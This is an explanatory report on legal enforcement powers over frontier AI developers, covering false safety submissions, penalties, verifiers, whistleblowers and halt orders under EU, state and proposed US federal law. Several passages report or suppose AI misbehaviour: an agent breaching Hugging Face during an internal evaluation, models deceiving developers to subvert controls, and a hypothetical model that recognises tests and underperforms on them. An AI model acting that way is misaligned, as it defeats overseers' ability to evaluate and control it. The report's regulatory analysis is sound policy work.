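# Enforcement powers over AI developers: penalties for false safety submissions and the power to halt a model

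## What developers submit and what a regulator can do with it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models using more computation than a legal threshold, often 10²⁶ operations. The European Union and three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws that require these companies to state in writing what their most capable models can do, what serious harm could follow and what the company does to prevent it. A submission is any such document that the law requires a developer to file with a regulator or publish. Enforcement powers let a government test whether a submission is true, punish the company if it is not and, in some regimes, stop the company from training, using or releasing the model. In the United States, most powers to stop a model exist only in bills. In June 2026, the federal government used export-control law to restrict two models made by the AI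 company Anthropic.

The regulator depends on the company for nearly everything it knows about a model, because the test results, the training records and the staff who understand the model are all inside the company. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add that some of this knowledge is tacit, so even a duty to share information may not bring it out. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to build their own expertise, but developers still see a new model first and know it better. Developers also have a reason to present the model well, since an early release can win customers and investors ahead of rivals, and reporting a serious flaw may force a delay.

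The gap is widest for unreleased models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began during an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. An official who inspected only products on the market would not have examined that model.

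### The submissions

The broadest and most common document is the safety framework, a company's plan for assessing and reducing the risks of all its frontier models. It typically names dangerous capabilities, explains how the company will measure them, and sets thresholds at which the company will add safeguards. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found a framework requirement in all nine. A framework helps a regulator judge the company as a whole, first on whether its rules for itself are good enough and later on whether it followed them.

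The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would require every frontier developer to publish a model report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Each report would describe a single model. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Trahan's office lists the required contents as capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, and the developer could redact trade secrets and security details. The report is relevant to the decision to release a model, but a regulator has no time to influence that decision if the report is published on release day.

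A safety case is more demanding. Buhl and colleagues define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting, and the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades. Their sketch for a current model has four parts:

- The objective is a limit on risk: the yearly chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million.
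- The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because it lacks the capabilities.
- The evidence includes test results, expert consultation and reports from outside testers who attack the system.
- The scope fixes the conditions, such as public access through an online account, and allows for about a year of improvement in the tools around the model. After that the developer must write a new case.

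A safety case can take its capability thresholds from a framework, but it must also justify them by explaining why a model below them is safe enough to deploy. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, regulators must approve a safety case before they license a facility or operator, so safety cases suit a yes-or-no decision. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, that critics say safety cases give false assurance, and that in 2024 nobody knew how to write an adequate one for much more dangerous systems. Safety cases are not among the duties that CSIS found common to all nine regimes.

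Incident reports describe what has already gone wrong. The FRONTIER Act's list of critical safety incidents includes theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters of the trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. These reports help a regulator decide whether a model should stay in use and whether the company's earlier documents are still accurate. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report, California's SB 53 sets deadlines according to severity, and the AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill of July 2026, would allow 15 days.

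For incident reporting, coverage matters more than speed. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Kill Switch bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach, which prompted much of the interest in the bill, might not have required a report under those terms.

Outside assessments are the only submissions that the developer doesn't write. An auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, and an independent verifier judges whether the framework is adequate. The FRONTIER Act as introduced uses both. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would undergo a yearly audit. A very large one, above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also retain a verifier that the Commerce Department licenses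 and that can see unredacted records at any time. The developer would pick its own verifier, which is an obvious weak point, and the bill would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, report each year on how independent the verifiers are. Among the states, Illinois made third-party evaluation compulsory, while California and New York dropped it before the final text.

### Four responses

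A regulator that doubts a developer's submission, or believes it and is alarmed by the contents, can request more information, order a correction, penalise the company, or halt the work. The EU AI Act gives the European Commission some form of each power over general-purpose models.

A regulator can ask for more information by demanding the logs behind a claim, interviewing staff or running new tests. This suits a document that is thin or unclear, and is the least burdensome option for both sides. The regulator can also issue a correction order, which requires the company to make specific changes, such as repeating an evaluation or tightening security around the model's weights, while the rest of its work continues.

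Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act as introduced lists fines for violations and emergency orders for imminent danger, but no intermediate power to order a repair. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, asked the bill's sponsors for tools to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Fathom has a stake in the verification market that the bill would create, but its criticism is sound. A verifier's finding that safeguards fall short is of limited use if the government must then wait for the danger to become acute.

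Penalties apply after a company has missed a submission, filed one that is late or false, or broken a promise in its own framework. They make the next submission safer only if companies expect to pay. A halt order is meant to prevent harm, so it can apply even when nobody has lied or broken a rule. It can also stop short of a full shutdown. Under the Kill Switch bill, the Department of Homeland Security could first tell a company to limit access, cut computing power or disable one capability, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. A licensing law instead bars a company from releasing a model until the regulator approves it.

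California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. CSIS observed in mid-2026 that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York had kept this requirement. Within weeks, two federal bills proposed powers to halt a model, and by December the main frontier AI bills in both chambers of Congress included such a power.

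A duty to submit is weak without these responses. If a company files a framework with vague thresholds, a regulator who cannot ask for more cannot tell whether the vagueness hides a problem. If the regulator finds the problem anyway but cannot order a correction, the company may leave it in place. A company that files a false document faces no consequence unless someone can penalise it. The hardest case is an honest report that a model is dangerous. The company has complied in full, so there is no violation to punish, and the regulator can act on the report only if it has the power to restrict the model.

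Publication allows some checking without a regulator, since researchers, customers and journalists can compare a company's promises with its conduct. This checking is less effective where the company may redact the important parts, and even less effective for internal use, which outsiders seldom see.

### The case for reporting without sanctions

Buhl and colleagues describe a more modest arrangement, in which a regulator could require safety cases for frontier models but would have no formal power to penalise the developer or restrict deployment. Officials would learn how to review safety cases and see the best current safety practices, which they could turn into standards for less advanced systems. The government would add enforcement powers only if evidence emerged that future models pose serious risk. The paper presents this as a flexible interim measure and as one of several uses for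 safety cases, including compliance with binding rules.

In aviation, NASA runs a confidential reporting system for pilots and other staff, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives penalties for unintended violations that they report promptly. People disclose more when they will not lose their licence for an honest report. But the waiver does not cover accidents or crimes, and the FAA can still ground aircraft. This example is probably a reason for an AI regulator to protect candid reporters, but not a reason to deny the regulator powers.

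The United States has tried a voluntary version of something close to the first stage. By June 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to examine models before release, and an executive order that month set up a voluntary framework for such access. These arrangements let officials see the models early but gave them no new power to act on what they found. CSIS notes that on 12 June the government issued an export-control directive to keep non-citizens from using two of Anthropic's models.

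The argument for a stage without sanctions is weaker now than it was in 2024. It assumes there is time to learn before the risk becomes serious, and a developer's own agents breaching an outside company is arguably the kind of evidence that Buhl and colleagues think should lead governments to scale up. A short period of leniency towards honest mistakes still makes sense where a regulator is new and has never reviewed a safety case.

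### Two legal distinctions

Civil liability means that a company owes money to the state, or must obey a court's order, because it broke a rule. In US law the government usually has to show only that the violation more likely than not occurred, and many civil rules require no proof that anyone meant to break them. Criminal liability requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and, for most serious offences, a guilty state of mind such as knowledge or wilfulness. It can also send individuals to prison. The FRONTIER Act as introduced sets civil penalties for violations in general and criminal liability for wilful breach of an emergency order. Other proposals would expose individuals to criminal liability much earlier. Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan would require executives to certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal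 Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The plan is still a framework, and she has not introduced a bill.

A government can act against AI developers under specific legislation, which names them and sets the conditions for action, or under general authority, which lawmakers granted for another or broader purpose. The main advantage of general authority is that it is available immediately when a model causes alarm and Congress has not acted. But its conditions were written for the original purpose. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so the June directive was based on users' citizenship rather than on whether the models were safe. Specific legislation takes longer, but it can set the required evidence, time limits and appeals in advance. It can also rule out the use of other powers. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would be the only means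 by which any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

### The laws and bills

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The binding regimes are therefore European or state law, and every federal entry in the table is a proposal.

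| Measure | Date passed or introduced | Coverage | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enacted June 2024 | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations or by designation | Duties apply since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | In force since January 2026 |
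| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved by mid-2026 | Frontier developers | State law |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Introduced September 2025 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Senate bill |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Three tiers of developer, starting at 10²⁶ operations | In House Energy and Commerce Committee; Trahan has since revised it |
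| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Systems with over $100 million in computing cost and at least $500 million in yearly revenue | In House Homeland Security Committee |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Announced by 4 December 2026 | Advanced AI models, before release | Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Outline 19 November 2026 | Frontier models, before internal use or release | Discussion draft |
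| AEGIS Act (Anthropic) | None | Frontier developers | Company draft |

The two newest federal bills go furthest. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime and the SAFE AI Act as a plan to place government evaluators inside the companies to test models against federal standards before internal use as well as release. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards. That limits what its penalties can do, because a company penalized mostly for breaking promises it wrote itself has a reason to promise little. The SAFE AI Act has a different drawback. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the Act's other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

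As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reports concerning catastrophic risk. Trahan's revision of 19 November would displace only state laws that offer weaker protection than the bill, and Hashim and colleagues say that none of the three bills would override stronger state law. Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, has not formally joined the new version.

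The federal bills will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Representative Ted Lieu, co-author of the Kill Switch bill, wants a vote before then. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, judge that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear and that the states may move faster than Congress.

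## What counts as a false submission and how it is discovered

To penalise a developer for a false submission, a regulator usually has to prove that the developer made a statement or left something out, and that the result was false or misleading. It usually also has to prove that the falsehood was material, meaning capable of influencing the decision of the body that relied on it, and that the developer had the state of mind the law requires, which can be anything from carelessness to wilful deceit. Laws combine these elements differently, so the same sentence in a safety report could be illegal in California and lawful under a federal bill.

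### The wording of three bans

California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such a statement about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* does not limit the ban to official filings, so a developer could break it in an interview or a blog post. The copy of the law in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The ban is limited by subject, so it would not cover a false claim about how well a model gives tax advice.

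SB 53 exempts a statement only if it was both "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". It does not require proof that the developer knew the statement was false. An executive who honestly repeated a claim that any careful developer would have checked would lose the exemption, because they acted in good faith but not reasonably. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists this exemption among the amendments that narrowed the bill before it passed.

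The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. The phrase is tied to the Commission's power to request information, so it most clearly covers answers to such requests. The Act does not require the error or gap to be material.

Section 4(e) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would forbid a developer to "knowingly make an inaccurate statement about, or convey a false impression regarding" any subject that its model report must cover. The phrase "false impression" is useful because it covers statements that are literally true but still deceive. The bill has the same good-faith exemption as SB 53, but the exemption would rarely apply here, because someone who knowingly makes an inaccurate statement is rarely acting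 in good faith.

| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act, section 4(e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Law | Bill, as introduced |
| Statements covered | Any statement on catastrophic risk or its management; for large developers, also on compliance with their frameworks | Chiefly answers to Commission requests | Model reports only |
| Omissions | Only if they make a statement misleading | Incomplete answers count | Only if they convey a false impression |
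| Materiality | Required | No express requirement | No express requirement |
| State of mind | None stated; honest and reasonable statements are exempt | Intent or negligence, for a fine | Knowledge |

A knowledge requirement gives a developer a reason to avoid demanding tests, because section 4(e) would not apply if the company never learned that its reassuring statement was wrong. The Californian and European legal standards deal with this better, since a company that avoids an obvious check has acted unreasonably or negligently.

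One contributor to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that a broad ban on false or misleading statements gives companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, since any remark might later look misleading. This is a fair worry about voluntary statements, but it has less force for the documents that the law requires, because a developer that leaves out a required subject has broken a different rule. The FRONTIER Act would cover only required documents, which would leave executives free to speak, but the bill would not cover a false safety claim in a press interview.

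### The gap for incident reports

Section 4(e) does not cover safety frameworks, the incident reports that the same bill would require within 72 hours, or the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers would send to the Commerce Department every three months. Oddly, a developer would break section 4(e) by knowingly misstating the languages its model supports, which a model report must list, but not by telling the department that a dangerous escape began in a customer's product when it began in the developer's own laboratory.

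The bill does penalize false statements in some other documents. A large developer that filed false information in its annual registration would owe a daily penalty, whatever its state of mind. A very large developer would owe one for a material misrepresentation or omission in the report it must send the department after each verifier's assessment. A court comparing these rules might conclude that Congress left incident reports out on purpose.

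The government would still have two arguments for punishing a false report. First, the bill would penalise any violation of section 4, and a report with a false date or a false account of the incident is arguably not the report that section 4 requires. No court has considered this argument. Second, the general federal statute on false statements, 18 U.S.C. 1001, makes it a crime to lie wilfully to a federal agency about something material, but using it requires a criminal prosecution. The bill as introduced therefore leaves a gap in its civil rules, which its sponsors could close by extending section 4(e) to every submission under section 4. Representative Trahan may yet do so, but she had not released the full text of her revised bill by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

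SB 53 handles false incident reports better than the FRONTIER Act would. Its ban covers false statements about catastrophic risk or its management, which will usually include a lie in an incident report. It also requires more detail, which matters because a report with little detail is hard to prove false. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists the required contents as the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short, plain description of what happened. The FRONTIER Act would require the first three and "information relating to such incident", leaving any further detail to regulations.

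### Why a safety judgement is hard to call false

Anyone with the test results can check a developer's claim that its model answered 31 of 100 questions correctly, but a claim that the model is safe to release is an opinion about an uncertain future, and honest experts can disagree about it.

The leading US decision on when an opinion counts as false is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a Supreme Court case about securities law. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors before a share sale that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought the shares claimed the statement was untrue. The securities statute made a company liable for an untrue statement of material fact even if nobody meant to deceive.

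The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. Under the ruling, an opinion can still be challenged if the speaker did not believe it. It can also be challenged if it contains a false fact, as when a company says it believes its televisions have the sharpest picture because of a patented technology that it does not use. Finally, it can be challenged if the speaker left out facts about how it reached the opinion and this misleads a reasonable reader. The Court's example was a company that says its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

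The argument from omission has limits. Readers do not expect every known fact to support an opinion, so a company does not have to mention that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues approved. Readers take hedges and industry customs into account. A plaintiff must also identify particular facts about what the company investigated or knew, which is hard to do from outside the company.

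A court applying SB 53 would probably borrow the reasoning in *Omnicare*, although the case does not bind it. Someone who reads that a model is safe assumes that the claim rests on serious testing, much as Omnicare's investors would have assumed that lawyers had looked at the contracts. However, the securities statute concerned untrue statements of fact, while SB 53 bans false or misleading statements without limiting the ban to statements of fact. A regulator's technical staff may also read a safety report more sceptically than an investor reads a prospectus.

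A safety case offers much more to check than a one-line conclusion in a model report. In the version Buhl and colleagues set out, the evidence includes a detailed explanation of how the developer produced each result, and their sketch lists the evaluation script and the names of the experts consulted. These are matters of fact, as is much of the scope, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are running. The claim that the risk is acceptable is a judgement, but the developer also has to state how confident it is in each claim, and a regulator can compare that with what the developer's staff told each other.

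Lawmakers can give regulators more facts to check by writing narrower duties. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) observes that specific rules, such as a duty to follow a set evaluation protocol, are easier to enforce than broad principles, such as a duty to be safe. But specific rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking, so the chapter recommends starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and adding rules as regulators learn. This seems right for the safety measures themselves, but reporting duties can be specific sooner. A law can let the developer choose its own tests and still require it to state which tests it ran, on which version of the model and with which safeguards switched off.

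### One claim, four sets of facts

Suppose a developer publishes a model report with the sentence "this model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons". The word "meaningful" makes this a judgement, so whether it breaks the law depends on the developer's basis for it.

The simplest case is a clerical error. Suppose a model scored 43% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, above the 40% at which the developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards, and an employee typed 34%. The figure is false, and it is material because the correct one would have undermined the report's conclusion. Section 4(e) of the FRONTIER Act would not apply, because nobody knew the figure was false. Under SB 53, the developer would have a good defence if it had sensible checks in place, but a poor one if nobody compared the report with the results. If the developer had given the figure to the Commission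 in answer to a request, the Commission would face much the same question about negligence. If the employee had typed 42%, which is still above the threshold, the error would hardly be material in California, but the figure would still be incorrect under EU rules.

Now suppose the score is accurate, but the developer knew that the test was weak. It tested a version of the model that it had trained to refuse the questions, so the low score measured refusals rather than knowledge. Its own researchers had warned that determined users could get round the refusals. Every figure in the report is true, but the report is misleading because readers will assume that the conclusion rests on a real inquiry. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act's language on false impressions both cover this, and the EU wording would apply if the developer gave the Commission the same account. The developer could avoid liability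 by describing the test and its limits honestly, which is what a regulator should want. Since no evaluation is complete, the parties would argue in court about how weak a test has to be before failing to disclose its weakness is misleading.

An internal memo that contradicts the report can be strong evidence of a lie, depending on who wrote it and how the company responded. Suppose the head of biological testing wrote that the model had talked volunteers through a step they could not manage alone, and executives published the sentence without answering her. A court could infer that the executives did not believe the sentence, or that they hid a fact readers needed. If six other reviewers had examined her evidence and given reasons for disagreeing, the case would be more like that of the junior lawyer in *Omnicare*, and the report would probably not be misleading even if she later proved right.

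The employee who drafted the report may never have seen the memo, and US courts disagree about whether a company's knowledge includes the combined knowledge of its employees. This disagreement matters most under the FRONTIER Act, which requires knowledge. Under SB 53, a developer could hardly call its statement reasonable if it had not asked its head of testing.

In the last version, the model detected that it was being tested, and the developer did not know. The model gave poor answers to questions that looked like an evaluation but would give good ones to a real attacker, so the report's scores are accurate but its conclusion is wrong. Because the developer sincerely gave that conclusion as an opinion, it does not count as a false statement on the reasoning in *Omnicare*. If the developer had instead stated as fact that the model could not help, the statement would be false, but the developer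 would still escape section 4(e) because it did not know this, and the other two laws if it had taken reasonable care.

What counts as reasonable care is changing. In September 2025, Anthropic reported in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. A developer that does not look for such behaviour in late 2026 would struggle to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

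This last version is the most dangerous of the four, and penalties help least with it because nobody has lied and the regulator mainly needs to learn the truth. The developer may have to file an incident report once it finds out. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act treat a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer as a critical safety incident if it subverts the developer's controls or monitoring and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Both exclude evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour, but a test of biological knowledge is not designed to do so.

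### Document demands and model evaluations

A reader of the published report could not tell these situations apart. The evidence that distinguishes them is in test logs, internal messages and the model itself, and the EU has the most direct powers to obtain it. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. The Commission must state its purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. It sent its first binding requests in August 2026.

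A demand for test logs would probably expose the clerical error. Officials might also obtain the memo if they asked for internal assessments in terms broad enough to include it. They cannot obtain the results of a test that the developer never ran, and a company that expects such demands may start to put less in writing.

Article 92 goes further and allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model itself, either when the documents are not enough to establish whether the provider complies or to investigate systemic risk. The office can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Its evaluators could rerun the weak test properly if they obtained a version of the model without the refusal training, because they would measure the same refusals that the developer did if they used the public interface.

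Test recognition is harder to detect. A model that recognised the developer's evaluation may also recognise the Commission's, so matching results prove little unless the evaluators also look for signs that the model recognised the test. Both articles are also limited because the Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the EU market, so the Commission may never examine a model used only internally.

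California's SB 53 contains no comparable powers. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), notes that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. ARI was campaigning against the use of SB 53 as a national standard, but its description is accurate. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), only the attorney general can enforce the Act's reporting rules. The office has general powers to subpoena documents, but someone first has to give it a reason to use them.

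The FRONTIER Act as introduced would not give the Commerce Department a general power to demand documents. The department would receive an unredacted copy of anything a developer published with redactions, and could ask to see a verifier's full report and the material behind it. It could also order a new assessment of a very large developer at any time, including to reproduce or validate earlier findings. This comes close to a power to retest, but it would not cover smaller frontier developers, whose models could be just as capable.

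### Records, auditors and verifiers

All of these powers depend on the evidence still existing. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years any information they redact from a published document, but it has no similar rule for the test logs, drafts and messages behind the document. The FRONTIER Act would copy the rule on redactions. It would also require large developers to keep each audit report for as long as they deploy a model and five years beyond that, and very large developers and their verifiers to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years. A developer could therefore lawfully delete an unfavorable memo or raw test results, unless a verifier had relied on them or an investigation was already expected.

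The penalty clause for the bill's verification rules also seems to contain a mistake. It lists the subsections of section 5 that developers would pay a penalty for breaking, including (k), which concerns state attorneys general and puts no duty on developers. It leaves out (l), the duty to keep records, and (n), the duty to show the government unredacted material. The US attorney general could still ask a court to order compliance, but the order could not restore records that a developer had already deleted.

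Auditors and verifiers can examine a company before anyone suspects a lie. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a large developer's yearly auditor would have access to its records, staff and systems. The developer could still restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. But the auditor would check only compliance with the framework, so if the framework permitted the weak biological test, the auditor could find full compliance and miss the problem.

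A very large developer's verifier judges the framework itself, so it could criticise the test. It would report at least every six months, describe any material limit on its access, and certify that its report omitted nothing material. But the developer has to open its files only "upon request", and the bill doesn't require it to volunteer a dissenting memo, so the verifier needs to know what to ask for.

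The verifier's incentives are mixed. The developer hires it, and the bill would shield it from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. But it would lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short on safety, unless it could show that it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out. This gives the verifier a reason to record problems in writing. The bill would also forbid a verifier to knowingly misrepresent or omit anything material, but the civil penalties in section 5 apply only to developers, so the main sanction for a dishonest verifier would still be losing its licence.

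### Whistleblowers

Employees are the people most likely to reveal the memo, and SB 53 protects some of them. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a developer may not prevent or punish a disclosure by a covered employee to the attorney general, a federal authority or a person with responsibility inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A materially false statement violates the Act, so an employee who exposes one can qualify without also proving danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

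The final law protects only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, whereas an earlier version of the bill referred simply to employees. An engineer on another team who came across the memo, or a contractor who ran the tests, might not qualify.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no whistleblower section. Broadband Breakfast reports that support for AI whistleblowers is part of a separate package, the American Leadership in AI Act, which Representatives Lieu and Obernolte introduced in April. The EU's AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

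Whistleblowers can reveal only what somebody inside the company knows, so they would not help with an unnoticed typing error or a model that had fooled everyone. They are particularly useful because they can tell a regulator or a verifier which document to ask for, which makes the formal powers much more effective.

### Statements that become untrue

A developer may learn after publication that a statement was wrong when it was made. A statement that was right can also become wrong later, when users build better tools around a model that increase its abilities without changing the model itself. Under US securities law, many courts require a company to correct a statement once it learns the statement was wrong when made, but they are less willing to require updates to one that was right at the time. A safety regulator needs to require both corrections and updates, since the danger is the same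 in either case.

The closest provision in the FRONTIER Act is section 5(i), which requires the verifier to send a supplemental report if it determines that an earlier finding of acceptable risk control is no longer valid, or that the fixes it recommended would no longer be adequate. It must also send one if something the developer told the Commerce Department after an assessment has become inaccurate or materially misleading. The verifier has seven days to send the report to the department and the developer, and must include a view on whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer then has seven days to tell the verifier what it will do, and the verifier has seven more to judge whether that is enough. The developer must send its response and the verifier's opinion to the department within 21 days of receiving the report.

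This is fast but starts only when the verifier reaches its conclusion. A developer that discovered its model had recognised a test would have no duty under section 5(i) to tell anyone, and only very large developers would have a verifier.

The bill's other provisions do not close this gap. A substantial modification would require a new model report, but the bill defines such a modification as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, so new knowledge about an unchanged model does not count. The Commerce Department would have to give developers a way to amend incident reports "as necessary", which reads more like an option for developers than an obligation.

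SB 53 requires a new report only for a new or substantially modified model. Its exemption protects a statement that was honest and reasonable when the developer made it. If the developer repeats the statement after learning that it is false, it has made a new statement, which the exemption does not cover. It is much less clear whether leaving the old report on the developer's website breaks the law.

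Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep their technical documentation up to date. But they have to hand it over only on request, so a developer could make a correction that the Commission never sees.

A clearer rule would require a developer that learns of a material inaccuracy in any submission to correct it within a fixed number of days, and would waive the penalty if the original error was honest. The developer in the test-recognition example would then have little to lose by coming forward. If it stayed silent past the deadline, the regulator would need to prove only what the developer had learned and when, which is easier than proving what its staff believed when they published.

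## Civil penalties and whether they deter

A developer that finds a false statement in its own safety report can correct it or stay silent, and the choice depends partly on money. A company that stays silent pays nothing unless someone discovers the falsehood, proves it and collects a penalty. The maximum penalty ranges from $1 million per violation in California to 3% of worldwide annual revenue in the EU, which is more than $1 billion for the largest developers.

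### Three ways to size a penalty

Under California's SB 53, a company can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident or failing to follow its own framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. A company with $40 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes.

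The ban on false statements applies to every frontier developer, but only large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, are subject to the penalty. The attorney general could try to penalize a smaller company under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices in general and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

Even a low cap can produce a large total penalty if a court counts many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. The violations were individual brochures, advertisements and sales contacts. A safety report is one document, and even if a court counted each false sentence in it, the number of violations would be unlikely to reach the thousands.

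New York's RAISE Act, as amended, also caps penalties, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The version the legislature first passed set those caps at $10 million and $30 million. The federal FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June. That draft already departed from the penalty structure of the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

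Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a developer that knowingly misstated something in a model report would owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day the violation continued would count as a new one. The same rate would apply to material misrepresentations in a very large developer's post-assessment report. False registration details would carry a fixed penalty of $10,000 a day, with no discretion to reduce it. The rival AI Kill Switch Act has penalties of up to $2 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast. Both bills set much higher penalties for defying a halt order.

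How long a false statement "continues" is unclear. The U.S. House of Representatives text forbids a developer to "make" an inaccurate statement, and a court could hold that the developer finished making it on the day of publication. The maximum penalty would then be $1 million, as in California. But the bill also forbids a developer to "convey a false impression", and a report arguably does that for as long as it stays on the developer's website. Congress could settle the point by stating that the violation lasts until the developer publishes a correction.

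The third method ties the maximum fine to turnover. Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that ignores a request for documents or refuses the Commission access to the model for an evaluation. This is sensible, because if the maximum for withholding evidence were lower, a company would do better to withhold it than to lie about it. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets the amount.

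| Measure | Status, early December 2026 | Maximum for a false submission | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | $1 million per violation; large developers only | State attorney general, in court |
| New York RAISE Act | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State attorney general, in court |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Law | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
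| FRONTIER Act, model reports | Bill, as introduced | $1 million per violation per day | US attorney general or participating state attorneys general, in court |
| FRONTIER Act, registration | Bill, as introduced | $10,000 per day, fixed | The same |

### The deterrence condition

The usual test of whether a penalty deters comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that people break rules when they expect to profit from it. For a company, the condition for deterrence is

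p × F > G

where p is the chance that the company pays the penalty, F is the size of the penalty and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule. Dividing both sides by p gives the smallest penalty that works, which is anything above G ÷ p.

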